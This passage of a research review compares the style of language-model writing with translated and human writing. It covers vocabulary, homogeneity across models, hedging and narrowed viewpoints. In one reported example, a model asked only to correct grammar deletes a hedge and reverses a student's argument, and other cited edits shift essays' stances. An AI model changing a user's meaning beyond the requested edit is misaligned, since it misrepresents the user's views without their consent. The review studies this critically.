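> The closure of the library sparked widespread frustration, highlighting residents' deep attachment to shared spaces and underscoring ongoing concerns about council maintenance.

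| | Neighbour's account | Model-style account |
|---|---|---|
| Different words out of 22 | 19 | 21 |
| Share of content words | 45% | 73% |
| Average word length (letters) | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Words per sentence | 11 | 22 |
| Nouns made from verbs | 0 | 4 |
| Present participial clauses | 0 | 2 |

The model-style account has a more varied vocabulary, longer words and a longer sentence. It lies further towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension, so it would suit a consultant's report better than a casual conversation.

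The second sentence also says nothing specific about the library, so it would still work if "library" were replaced with "museum" or "playground". The neighbour's leaking roof would make no sense for a playground. If ten notices used the second sentence and changed only the name of the building, each would have a type-token ratio of 0.95, but together they would contain only 30 different words in 220, a ratio of 0.14. Each notice would score as highly varied in Kendro's window, while Massaro's count over the whole collection would reveal the template.

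### Which of Baker's tendencies fit

Simplification describes model prose poorly. Translators usually use a lower share of content words than other authors, but assistant models use a higher share. The models that Nieth and colleagues tested also used longer words than people in every register. Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey includes five studies that found a difference in the complexity of sentence structure, and four of them found model text more complex. Model text does look simpler in its range of patterns, with fewer kinds of construction in news, less varied punctuation and more repeated phrases. The result for vocabulary depends on the model and on whether researchers measure single texts or whole collections.

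The most useful evidence on normalization comes from models that edit human writing, because their edits can be compared with the original. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk asked GPT-3.5 to polish 3,000 passages from research papers. The polished passages used longer and more complex words but a less varied vocabulary. Papers published after ChatGPT's release showed a similar change, with "utilize" becoming more common and "use" less common. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models told to make minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

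Here GPT-3.5 used "utilize", which sounds proper in formal writing, rather than the more common "use". Translators into English similarly favor formality when they keep the optional "that" and avoid contractions. Normalization is a fair description if the norm is formal, informational prose, but a poor one if the norm is what people usually write in each register, because models often depart from that, most clearly in conversation.

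Even the first description may not hold for newer models. These comparisons of register include no model later than 2025, and the 2026 models that Clark and colleagues studied wrote compressed phrases such as "calendar it", which are not standard formal English.

The evidence for explicitation is weaker than it looks. Milička and colleagues found that models moved strongly towards "explicit reference" in English, and towards greater cohesion in Czech. But nominalizations and phrases joined by "and" raise a text's score on Biber's explicit-reference dimension, while adverbs of time and place lower it. The second account of the library has more of the features that raise the score, yet it leaves out who closed the building, when and why. Baker's translator added information by explaining which Truman the author meant, whereas the assistants in Gude's study left out names and dates. Some studies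 in the survey also found fewer conjunctions such as "because" and "although" in model text, which would leave readers to infer more of the reasoning.

Levelling out has the best support, though not in every register. Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of all 67 features within each register. Model texts tended to vary less than human ones in research articles, how-to guides, stories and news, although Apertus 70B and the smaller Llama were within the human range for research articles. In conversation, model texts varied more than human ones.

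That exception may result from how Nieth and colleagues scaled each feature, which was in units of its standard deviation among human texts. If people almost never use a construction in speech, its standard deviation is tiny, and a model that uses it now and then will appear to vary a lot. All the models overused one such construction in conversation, the formal "to whom I spoke" instead of "who I spoke to". Repeating the calculation without the rarest features would show whether the conversations really were more varied.

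Redelinghuys looked for registers moving closer together in translations, which is also different from lower variance within each register. The drift towards informational prose suggests that registers do move closer together in model text, but measuring this would require comparing the distances between registers in human and model text. Models also differ from one another. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters, and some models covered a wider range of styles than others. Two further questions are whether answers to the same prompt are unusually alike and whether models hedge more than people.

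### A three-way comparison

These studies mostly compare models with people who write freely, while Baker's tendencies describe how translators differ from those people. A direct test would need original, translated and model-written texts in one language, matched by genre, period and length and measured in the same way. Valentini and colleagues came closest, but they used parliamentary speeches and encyclopedia articles, which cover few registers. Their classifiers also learned whatever features separate translations from originals, so the study did not test each of Baker's tendencies separately.

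For each feature, researchers could subtract the average in original texts from the average in translations and put the differences in a list, **t**. Doing the same for model texts would give a second list, **m**. The cosine of the angle between **t** and **m** would be close to 1 if models depart from ordinary writing in the same direction as translators, close to 0 if the two departures are unrelated, and negative if they are opposed. On present evidence, formality would raise the cosine and the share of content words would lower it. Variances would need a separate comparison, since averages don't show levelling out.

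The translations should come from several source languages, so that the effects of one language aren't mistaken for general habits of translators. Each human text should have a different author or translator, and the model texts should come from several models, including base models and at least one model from 2026. The models would also need the same facts as the human writers. Otherwise, a lack of invented details would again be mistaken for a narrow style.

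Part of the material for Czech already exists. Milička and colleagues used the Czech collection Koditex but left out its translations because machines might have produced or helped with some of them. An easy first version of the test would be to add back the translations that people made unaided, as a third group, and score them on the same eight dimensions.

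## Whether model outputs resemble one another more than human texts do

Nieth and colleagues found that model texts varied less than human texts in most registers, but those texts covered many subjects. Readers would notice levelling out more if models gave much the same answer to the same question each time. Testing this requires many answers to each prompt, both from one model and from several, and a standard for how similar the answers should be.

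### The Artificial Hivemind study

In the best-known test, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions people had asked GPT-4 and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. (This is not the Jiang who studied Chinese translations.) One prompt asked for a metaphor involving time, and another for a short blurb introducing an invented religion. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The models sampled words roughly in proportion to their probability, leaving out the least likely ones.

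Jiang and colleagues used the cosine similarity of embeddings to measure how alike the answers were, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Among the 1,250 answers that 25 of the models gave to each prompt, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. The researchers wrote that the metaphors about time formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

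For comparison, they used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues thought that standard too easy. They obtained the answers of 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. For 50 prompts, a clustering program separated the ideas by their embeddings. For 15 prompts, a language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the main idea of each answer.

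These pairs of answers had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score high even when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief.

Some of the effect remained. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs answering the same prompt passed 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The 61% includes pairs that share an idea, so any group whose members sometimes think alike would show some excess. By a rough calculation, even if every pair that shared an idea passed 0.8, between 43% and 52% of all pairs would have to share one to reach 61%. The figures come from slightly different sets of answers, but they suggest that two answers to the same prompt very often make the same point.

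The finding about eight models is harder to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each model's answers were quite unlike the others', and from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. Eight lies between the two, and nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim about two clusters. They asked fifteen mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Only one image dominated the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Rarer images included a glacier, a candle and a currency. In the original models' answers, the river was even more common, at 90.2%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%.

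The tail of rare images is thinner than these figures suggest, because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Of the 37 images, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave only one. The exponential of the entropy *H* gives an "effective number" of images, the number of equally common images that would produce the same entropy. It was 6.2 for all the answers but only 1.9 for the 617 that gave a single metaphor. So the correction to the original paper does not make the models look less repetitive on this prompt. But "time" was a favourable example for showing repetition, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

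Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, after the criticism appeared. They now describe two visually prominent regions and acknowledge that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline. They still conclude that the models show a pronounced hivemind effect.

Similarity scores are also only a rough guide to what readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate 90 pairs of model answers. Embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. Scores from matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly, at 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but readers gave it two out of five for overall similarity.

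### Why human answers matter

A model's answers alone can't show whether it is more repetitive than people. Suppose a model is asked 100 times to name something to bring to a picnic, and it answers "sandwiches" 70 times and gives a different answer each of the other 30 times. Two of its answers chosen at random will match 49% of the time. If 68 of 100 people also said "sandwiches", their answers would match 46% of the time, and the model's answers would closely resemble theirs. If only 25 people said it and everyone else named something different, two human answers would match 6% of the time, and the model would be about eight times as repetitive as people.

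How much models agree also depends on the prompt. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) found that models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the 100 prompts from the hivemind study. But agreement was much higher on narrow prompts than on broad ones, such as those about the meaning of life, so an average over all the prompts obscures this difference.

### People and models on the same tasks

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) comes closest to a matched comparison. Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven assistant models from 2024, each from a different developer. In the first test, participants listed creative uses for an object such as a fork. In the second, they wrote a chain of up to twenty words, each suggested by the one before, and in the third, they named ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. Wenger and Kenett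 measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between whole lists, comparing people with other people and models with other models, so the result doesn't depend on one model repeating itself.

Wenger and Kenett found that the models' lists were much more alike than the people's on all three tests, although each model's answers were about as original as a person's when scored individually. The models also had many more words in common than the people did. Longer lists alone don't explain the gap, because it remained when Wenger and Kenett used only one-word answers (0.71 for models and 0.85 for people) and also appeared in the third test, where everyone gives ten words. To guard against participants who had secretly used a chatbot, they compared their human answers with older ones that other researchers had collected in person, and the two sets were about equally varied.

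Other studies also found less variety in model outputs than in human ones. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people and models took a phonemic fluency test, which asks for words beginning with a given letter. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced fewer than half as many different words as the people, although the total number of words was similar. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a similar shortfall when models matched words with colours. These studies compare repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people, so their comparisons are less fair to the models than Wenger and Kenett's.

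Evidence on longer writing is scarcer. Wenger and Kenett cite a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev, which found that college essays written by GPT models resembled one another more than people's essays did and contributed fewer new ideas.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Comparing exact one-word answers avoids the problems with embeddings. In July 2026, Tapan Parikh gave 44 models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes the October version, which covers 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most models answered each of 96 such prompts eight times.

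In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the models' responses. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for a tool, they said "hammer" 95% of the time. Asked simply to pick a word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time. They agreed much less in categories where no example stands out, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%. Limiting the models to a single word didn't cause the agreement, at least for trees, since "oak" led by the same margin when they could answer at any length.

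Even the models' less usual answers were alike. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were "mustard".

Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with those from an American study from about 2004, in which students listed members of each category. He counted only the first thing each student wrote. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. "Country" was one of the two exceptions. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

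Counting each model once, by its most frequent answer, did not reduce the gap between the models and the students. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

| Task | Measure | People | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | Distance between lists | 0.738 | 0.459 | Wenger and Kenett |
| Chain of associated words | Distance between lists | 0.835 | 0.534 | Wenger and Kenett |
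| Ten unrelated words | Distance between lists | 0.819 | 0.665 | Wenger and Kenett |
| Words beginning with a given letter | Different words produced | 476 | 226 (best model) | *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* |
| Example of a category | Share taken by the top answer | 36% | 69% | Parikh |

Parikh warns that the experiment is not matched, because the students wrote long lists while the models gave one word. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious best example. But American students are a fairly uniform group, so a broader sample of people would probably differ from the models even more.

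The census also bears on Vanmassenhove's argument that models make safe choices. The models rarely chose the most common word in general English. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetables. The top answer averaged 63% of the total, but would have averaged 12% if the models had picked among their answers in proportion to general word frequency. This doesn't refute Vanmassenhove's argument, which concerns how probable a word is in its context, and "carrot" may be the likelier reply to this question.

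Models can give more similar answers than people do without favoring the most common human answers. The models and the students shared a top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but the models named it only 3 times in 828.

### The average journalist

In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared the grammar of individual journalists and models. They used the 2023 base models and New York Times articles that Gude and colleagues later reused. For twelve journalists with more than 100 sentences each, and for each model, they compared how often every type of construction and word in a computer grammar appeared. Two journalists typically differed from each other more than a journalist differed from a model, and the models differed very little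 among themselves. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that a model looks like an average human author.

Geometry helps explain this result. If each journalist departs from the newspaper's average in an independent direction, with a typical squared distance of *σ*², then the squared distance between two journalists is about 2*σ*². Any text close to the average will therefore be nearer to each journalist than the journalists are to one another, whether a person or a model wrote it.

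A random mixture of sentences by all twelve journalists might pass the same test. The models' text also mixed subjects, because each model wrote from headlines across the whole paper, while a reporter may cover only football or Congress. Comparing each journalist with mixed human sentences would show how much of the result comes from the models themselves. The similarity among models is also less surprising because four of the six were different sizes of LLaMA.

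Zamaraeva and colleagues also combined the six models' output. This greatly widened the vocabulary but not the range of constructions, because the models used different rare words but much the same sentence patterns. The journalists used more than 5,000 dictionary entries that each individual model missed, and each model used fewer than 3,000 that the journalists missed. With the models combined, the journalists used 1,721 entries that the models missed, and the models used 2,398 that the journalists missed. The entropy of constructions in the combined output was 3.27, slightly below that of the largest LLaMA alone (3.28) and further below the journalists' 3.34.

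### Are models becoming more alike?

Qiu and colleagues found a related split in 18 assistant models from 2024 to 2026, which they summarize as saying "similar things in different words". They had each model answer 279 prompts from the hivemind collection at least 30 times. For each of 25 measures they calculated

*N* = (*D*ᵣ − *D*ᵦ) / (*D*ᵣ − *D*ᵥ),

where *D*ᵦ is the average distance between answers from different models, *D*ᵥ is the distance between answers from the same model, and *D*ᵣ is the distance between random answers to any prompts. An *N* of 1 means that switching models makes no difference. By embeddings, *N* was 0.91, and for variety of vocabulary it was 0.33.

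The contrast depends partly on the random pairs, which raise the same problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Answers to unrelated prompts have very different embeddings, but their vocabularies may be about equally rich. On both measures, the raw distance between answers from different models was about 75% greater than the distance between answers from the same model. Qiu and colleagues accept that *N* gives only a relative ranking, and they use the raw distances to study change over time.

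Those distances have shrunk on some measures and grown on others. In five families of open models, including Qwen and Gemma, the embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports a similar decline over three years of releases, from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models listed uses for objects. On the hivemind prompts, the decline was much smaller, from 0.34 to just above 0.32. But when Qiu and colleagues matched answers sentence by sentence, the models had moved 10% further apart. Differences between the models in vocabulary variety had also grown, by 78%.

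Answers from the same model also became more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 measures on which they changed significantly.

In the one-word census, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers than older ones, while several recent Claude models moved away from the consensus. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda every time Parikh asked for a cheese. Its choice differs from that of most models, but a person who asks it repeatedly will still get the same answer. On this evidence, a single model has become more predictable, and whether different models are converging depends on what researchers measure.

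### Translators and a decisive experiment

The evidence for levelling out is stronger for models than for translators. Corpas Pastor and colleagues found no convergence among Spanish translations, and Laviosa found it in newspaper articles but not in books. But a corpus of translations contains versions of many source texts, whose authors had different subjects and styles, whereas the hivemind study and the census hold the question constant. A closer comparison would have twenty translators and twenty models translate the same text, then measure how much the versions differ within each group.

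The decisive experiment for open-ended writing would be to give people the hivemind prompts. A hundred people from several countries could each answer a prompt once, supervised so that they can't use a chatbot. Researchers would also collect one answer from each of as many models as possible, and a hundred from a single 2026 model. The instructions about length should be the same for every answer. Judges who don't know where the answers came from would then group the answers by main idea.

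The measure to compare across groups is the chance that two answers in the same group share an idea. If that chance is higher among the different models than among the people, models as a group produce more uniform ideas than people do. If it is higher only in the hundred answers from the single model, the problem is repetition, which a reader could avoid by using several models. The judges should report results for narrow and broad prompts separately, since a difference on the broad ones would matter more.

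Writing from before 2022 would be a cheaper source of human answers. Old exam essays and forum replies to writing prompts often include hundreds of responses to the same question, and no chatbot could have written them. Models may have trained on the forum posts, so unpublished exam essays would be safer.

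## Whether models take fewer positions and hedge more

People often complain that chatbots hedge everything and never take a side. This complaint conflates how often a text contains hedges, whether the text as a whole takes a position, and how many different views appear across many answers. For example, a model could give much the same answer every time and still take a firm position in each one.

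Hedging is different from not taking a position. Asked whether a school should ban phones, someone might answer, "A ban helps some pupils and harms others, and each school has to weigh the two," which takes no position but contains no hedges. Another answer, "The phones should probably go, and perhaps the tablets too," recommends a ban and contains two hedges.

### Hedging in translations

Studies of hedging in translation mostly count epistemic markers, such as "may", "perhaps" and "we believe", which present a claim as possible or probable. *To hedge or not to hedge* (Kranich 2011) found that these markers were much more common in English popular science than in German. English authors particularly favoured markers of mere possibility, such as "maybe", while German authors preferred markers of high probability, such as "probably". German translations of English articles fell in between,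 so the translators had adapted only partly to German habits.

In *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, Kranich and Bicsár (2012) made the same comparison for companies' letters to shareholders. They counted 105 markers in American letters, 70 in German translations and 60 in letters originally written in German, using about 40,000 words of each. Because the translations did not differ significantly from the German originals, they concluded that the translators had adapted closely to German convention.

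That conclusion is partly due to the small number of markers. The translations had about 30% more markers per thousand words than the German originals, but a difference of that size is easy to miss with only 130 markers in total. On these figures, the rate in the translations was about two-thirds of the way from the American rate to the German one. The translators also changed the form of the markers. Verbs such as "we expect" and "we believe" made up 55% of the markers in the American letters, 29% in the translations and 20% in the German originals.

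Translators may be reluctant to remove a hedge because it indicates how committed the author is to a claim. *So prevedena poljudnoznanstvena besedila v slovenščini drugačna od izvirnih?* (Pisanski Peterlin, 2015) describes two studies that support this. Raija Markkanen and Hartmut Schröder found that three scientists who translated their own papers all changed the hedges considerably to suit their new readers. Anna Mauranen found that revisers, who correct the language of other people's papers, hardly changed the hedges because they regarded them as a matter for the author.

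Pisanski Peterlin's own study compared 30 popular science articles translated from English into Slovene with 30 written in Slovene. The translations had 10.0 epistemic expressions per thousand words and the originals had 7.9. Verbs account for the whole difference, especially reporting verbs such as "claims", which were five times as common in the translations. Without verbs, the translations had about 18% fewer expressions than the originals. The translators rarely used adjectives such as *morebiten* ("possible"), much as translators into Finnish neglect particles that have no counterpart in the source language.

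Pisanski Peterlin thinks the cause is very likely interference from English. The choice of magazines may also have contributed. The translations came from the Slovene edition of an international magazine, and the originals came from a Slovene magazine published several years earlier. If the international magazine quotes more scientists, it will contain more reporting verbs in any language.

None of these studies shows that translating makes people more cautious in general. All three used translations from English, and in each, translators used more markers than local authors did. Either interference from English or the risk avoidance Pym attributes to translators could explain this. Translations into English could separate the two explanations. English translated from German should contain fewer hedges than ordinary English if translators carry over German habits, and more if translating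 makes them cautious. For now, the evidence supports a mixture of adaptation and interference, which Kranich also describes in a later book, *Contrastive Pragmatics and Translation*.

Language models seem to adapt in a similar way. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59% of the markers that GPT-4o (2024) used in Japanese weakened a claim. The share that strengthened a claim was 53% in German, 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. These differences broadly match what linguists have documented about each language. They also count against the idea that a model carries English habits of hedging into every other language, although the researchers had shown the model a few example answers, which could have influenced its choices.

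### Hedges in model essays

The most detailed count of hedges in model essays contradicts the common complaint. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 essays by British university students with 145 that ChatGPT, using GPT-4 (first released in 2023), wrote on the same topics, including fox hunting, boxing and the lottery. (Feng Jiang is neither of the Jiangs cited earlier.) They counted hedges, boosters, attitude markers such as "unfortunately", and self-mentions such as "I".

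| Uses per 1,000 words | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 21.3 | 7.5 |
| Hedges other than "would" | 13.6 | 7.2 |
| Boosters | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Attitude markers | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Self-mentions | 3.2 | 0.1 |

A 500-word essay by a student therefore contained about eleven hedges, and one by GPT-4 about four. GPT-4 also used fewer boosters, so the ratio of hedges to boosters was nearly the same, at 2.2 for students and 2.4 for GPT-4. GPT-4 made more of its claims without indicating how certain they were. The main exception was "must", which GPT-4 used 83 times and the students 84 times.

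The word "would" makes up more than a third of the students' hedges, and some of that may come from the essay topics. An essay about banning boxing has to discuss what would happen next, and "many people would lose their jobs" is the ordinary way to describe an imagined situation. Jiang and Hyland checked every case by hand, but it is hard to tell when "would" expresses caution and when the grammar simply requires it. Excluding "would" narrows the gap, but the students still used nearly twice as many hedges as the model.

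The prompt may also have reduced hedging, since it told the model to write as an expert in academic writing and in "a persuasive writing style". The students may also be an unusual standard for comparison. Jiang and Hyland note that these students used far more stance markers than published research articles do, and may have overused them. But GPT-4 used fewer than the research articles too, so the choice of students can't fully explain the difference.

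Hyland's *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* (2026) gives a different version of the prompt, in which the model plays a competent student instead of an expert. This matters because an expert might be expected to write more like the author of a research article. According to the review, all five of Jiang and Hyland's studies used the same 290 essays, so the similar findings in their *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025) are not an independent test. Some independent support comes from two studies that Marco Bagni cites, from 2023 and 2024, in which learners of English used modal verbs and similar expressions to convey their stance more consistently than ChatGPT did.

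Studies of other kinds of writing give different results. Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, compared 100 articles by ChatGPT with 100 by people. Hedges and boosters were prominent in both sets, but ChatGPT again used fewer attitude markers and did not mention itself. The study appeared in January 2026, so the model dates from 2025 or earlier. Research articles have strong conventions about hedging, which a model may learn more easily than it learns to argue like a student.

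Instructions can raise the number of hedges considerably. In *Saying More Than They Know* (April 2026), the density of genuine uncertainty markers was 0.242 in model texts, compared with 0.182 and 0.283 in two groups of human texts. The researchers had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, and they think this probably raised the models' figure. The models also used more forceful rhetoric than either human group, relative to the uncertainty they expressed.

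*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026) reports that models asked to express uncertainty mostly used about one marker per sentence, even with no limit on the number. At twenty words per sentence, that would be 50 markers per thousand words, more than twice the students' rate. The comparison is loose because the models were answering test questions, not writing essays, but it suggests that the number of hedges can depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

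The results also depend on genre. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (July 2026) studies corrections of the form "not X, but Y", which are not hedges but are another way to qualify a claim. Claude models used them at less than a fifth of the human rate in informal answers to questions, and at about twice the human rate in speeches. An average over all genres would have hidden both differences.

Jiang and Hyland attribute the missing hedges to how a language model predicts the next word from the statistics of its training text. That seems incomplete, because the human writing in it contains plenty of hedges. The drift towards informational prose explains their absence better. Biber's involved–informational dimension treats hedges, boosters and first-person pronouns as features of involved language, so a model that writes informational prose everywhere should use fewer of all three, as GPT-4 did. Caution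 alone would have increased the hedges and reduced only the boosters.

### Essays that take no side

People may describe chatbots as hedging because they notice missing conclusions rather than words such as "perhaps". The most direct evidence about conclusions comes from a trial that Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues published in March 2026 in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

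Those 55 could use the model as they wished. Twenty-eight used it lightly, for instance to look things up, and 12 of the 28 refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily for the text. GPT-4o then labelled every essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

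The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money, or little interest in the task, may have been more likely to let the model write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as people without access, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which could be too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

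Comparing the light users with the group without access also helps check for self-selection. If heavy use merely attracted undecided people, the light users should be less neutral than the group without access, because many of the undecided people would be in the heavy-use group. If the light users are just as neutral as the group without access, the model is the more likely cause of the heavy users' neutrality.

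A judge choosing between for, against and neutral might also well label a definite claim neutral. An example is "Money makes poor people happier but does little for the rich", which is perhaps a better answer than a plain yes or no. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what those users thought. They describe questionnaires about participants' attitudes to language models, creativity and writing preferences, but no record of participants' views on money before writing. The heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

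A stronger trial would record each person's opinion, then randomly assign people to write alone, ask a model for advice, or have a model write the draft. Comparing each essay with its author's recorded opinion would show whether the model had weakened a view or the author never had one.

### Edits that change the argument

A second experiment in the same paper avoids self-selection because the researchers chose how to use the models. They started with 86 essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and to a version of Claude Haiku.

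Abdulhai and colleagues converted every draft and revision into embeddings and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. All three models moved the essays further, in roughly the same direction, and into a region that contained no human essays. The shift was still large when the researchers asked the models only to correct grammar.

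Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits tended towards support for self-driving cars, so the models did not all move the essays towards neutrality. In one of their examples, a student wrote that both sides made valid points but that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini removed the concession and wrote that "a careful assessment shows" the benefits outweigh the risks. In another essay, Gemini added that the cars present "a complex dual potential", which is closer to taking no side.

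In a third case, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which the comparison no longer supported.

The evidence that the essays moved in a common direction is stronger than the evidence about opinions. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so the essays could all shift the same way just because the models add nouns and remove pronouns. A two-dimensional map also discards most of the information in an embedding. The claim about support for self-driving cars is based on reading examples. A much better test would be to have people record each essay's conclusion before and after editing, without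 knowing who had edited it.

Peer reviews of scientific papers are useful here because reviewers have to commit to a score. Abdulhai and colleagues studied 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, each with one review that a detection program classed as human and one that it classed as model-written. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.) The model-written reviews were also 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human reviews commented more on clarity. In this setting, the models still made judgements, but they were more lenient than people and applied different standards.

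### A narrower set of views

A model could present two opposing proposals fairly every time and still never mention a third. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for proposals that models leave out. They wrote 64 versions of a prompt asking for a solution to climate change and gave each version to every model 50 times. One version asked for the "most promising concrete" approach in a single sentence.

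Peter and colleagues tested base and assistant versions of models from eight open families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Apertus. They also tested Claude Haiku, Llama 4, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the latest fast models from their developers in early 2026. They extracted key terms from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics, such as renewable energy and carbon pricing. In a manual check, 89% of the terms were in the right topic.

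The assistants mentioned renewable energy much more often than the base models did, and seldom mentioned political and social approaches or alternative economic systems. For large assistant models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but odds are not probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11 to 1, or 92% of answers, which is a large increase but less than five times as often.

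Models don't all leave out the same topics. Nuclear energy became rarer in the open assistant models, while the four fast models from early 2026 mentioned it much more often. Those four also promoted carbon pricing more, but in most other respects they showed the same pattern as the open assistants or a stronger version of it.

Peter and colleagues repeated the test on poverty and homelessness with the open models. The assistants mentioned retraining and universal basic income more often than the base models did, and reforms of landlordship and pensions less often. Vanmassenhove expects dominant views to crowd out others, which fits renewable energy better than universal basic income, since basic income is not a cautious or conventional proposal. The assistants seem to produce certain ideas more often, including some unconventional ones.

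Peter and colleagues compare assistant models with base models rather than with people. They argue that this makes the test conservative, because a base model has already lost some of the variety in human writing. But base models are also worse at following instructions, and the prompt's request for a "concrete" solution favours technical answers. The base version of Gemma 2's answer was "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", while the assistant version's was renewable energy with carbon capture. The second answer is narrower, but it also follows the prompt more closely. Removing the word "concrete" would show how much of the narrowing comes from following instructions.

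Wright and colleagues, whom Peter and colleagues cite, avoid this problem by comparing models with web search. They found that answers from 27 models contained a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. Search results are a sensible standard if the concern is what readers will come across, since many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine.

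Other studies examine whose opinions models express. Peter and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 which found that models most often reflect the views of a small, privileged part of the population. A model could cover every topic and still describe them all from that group's point of view.

Prompts can recover a little of the missing range. When Peter and colleagues asked the four fast models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering, the models' answers mentioned alternative economic systems and other neglected topics somewhat more often, but most versions of the prompt still produced almost no mention of them. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically on climate questions, stayed closest to the range of the base models, but its answers also neglected alternative economic systems.

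### Tests of even-handedness

AI companies also study how models handle disputed questions, but they mostly test whether a model treats opposing political sides alike. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A second model then grades the two answers on whether they are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the first model refused to answer.

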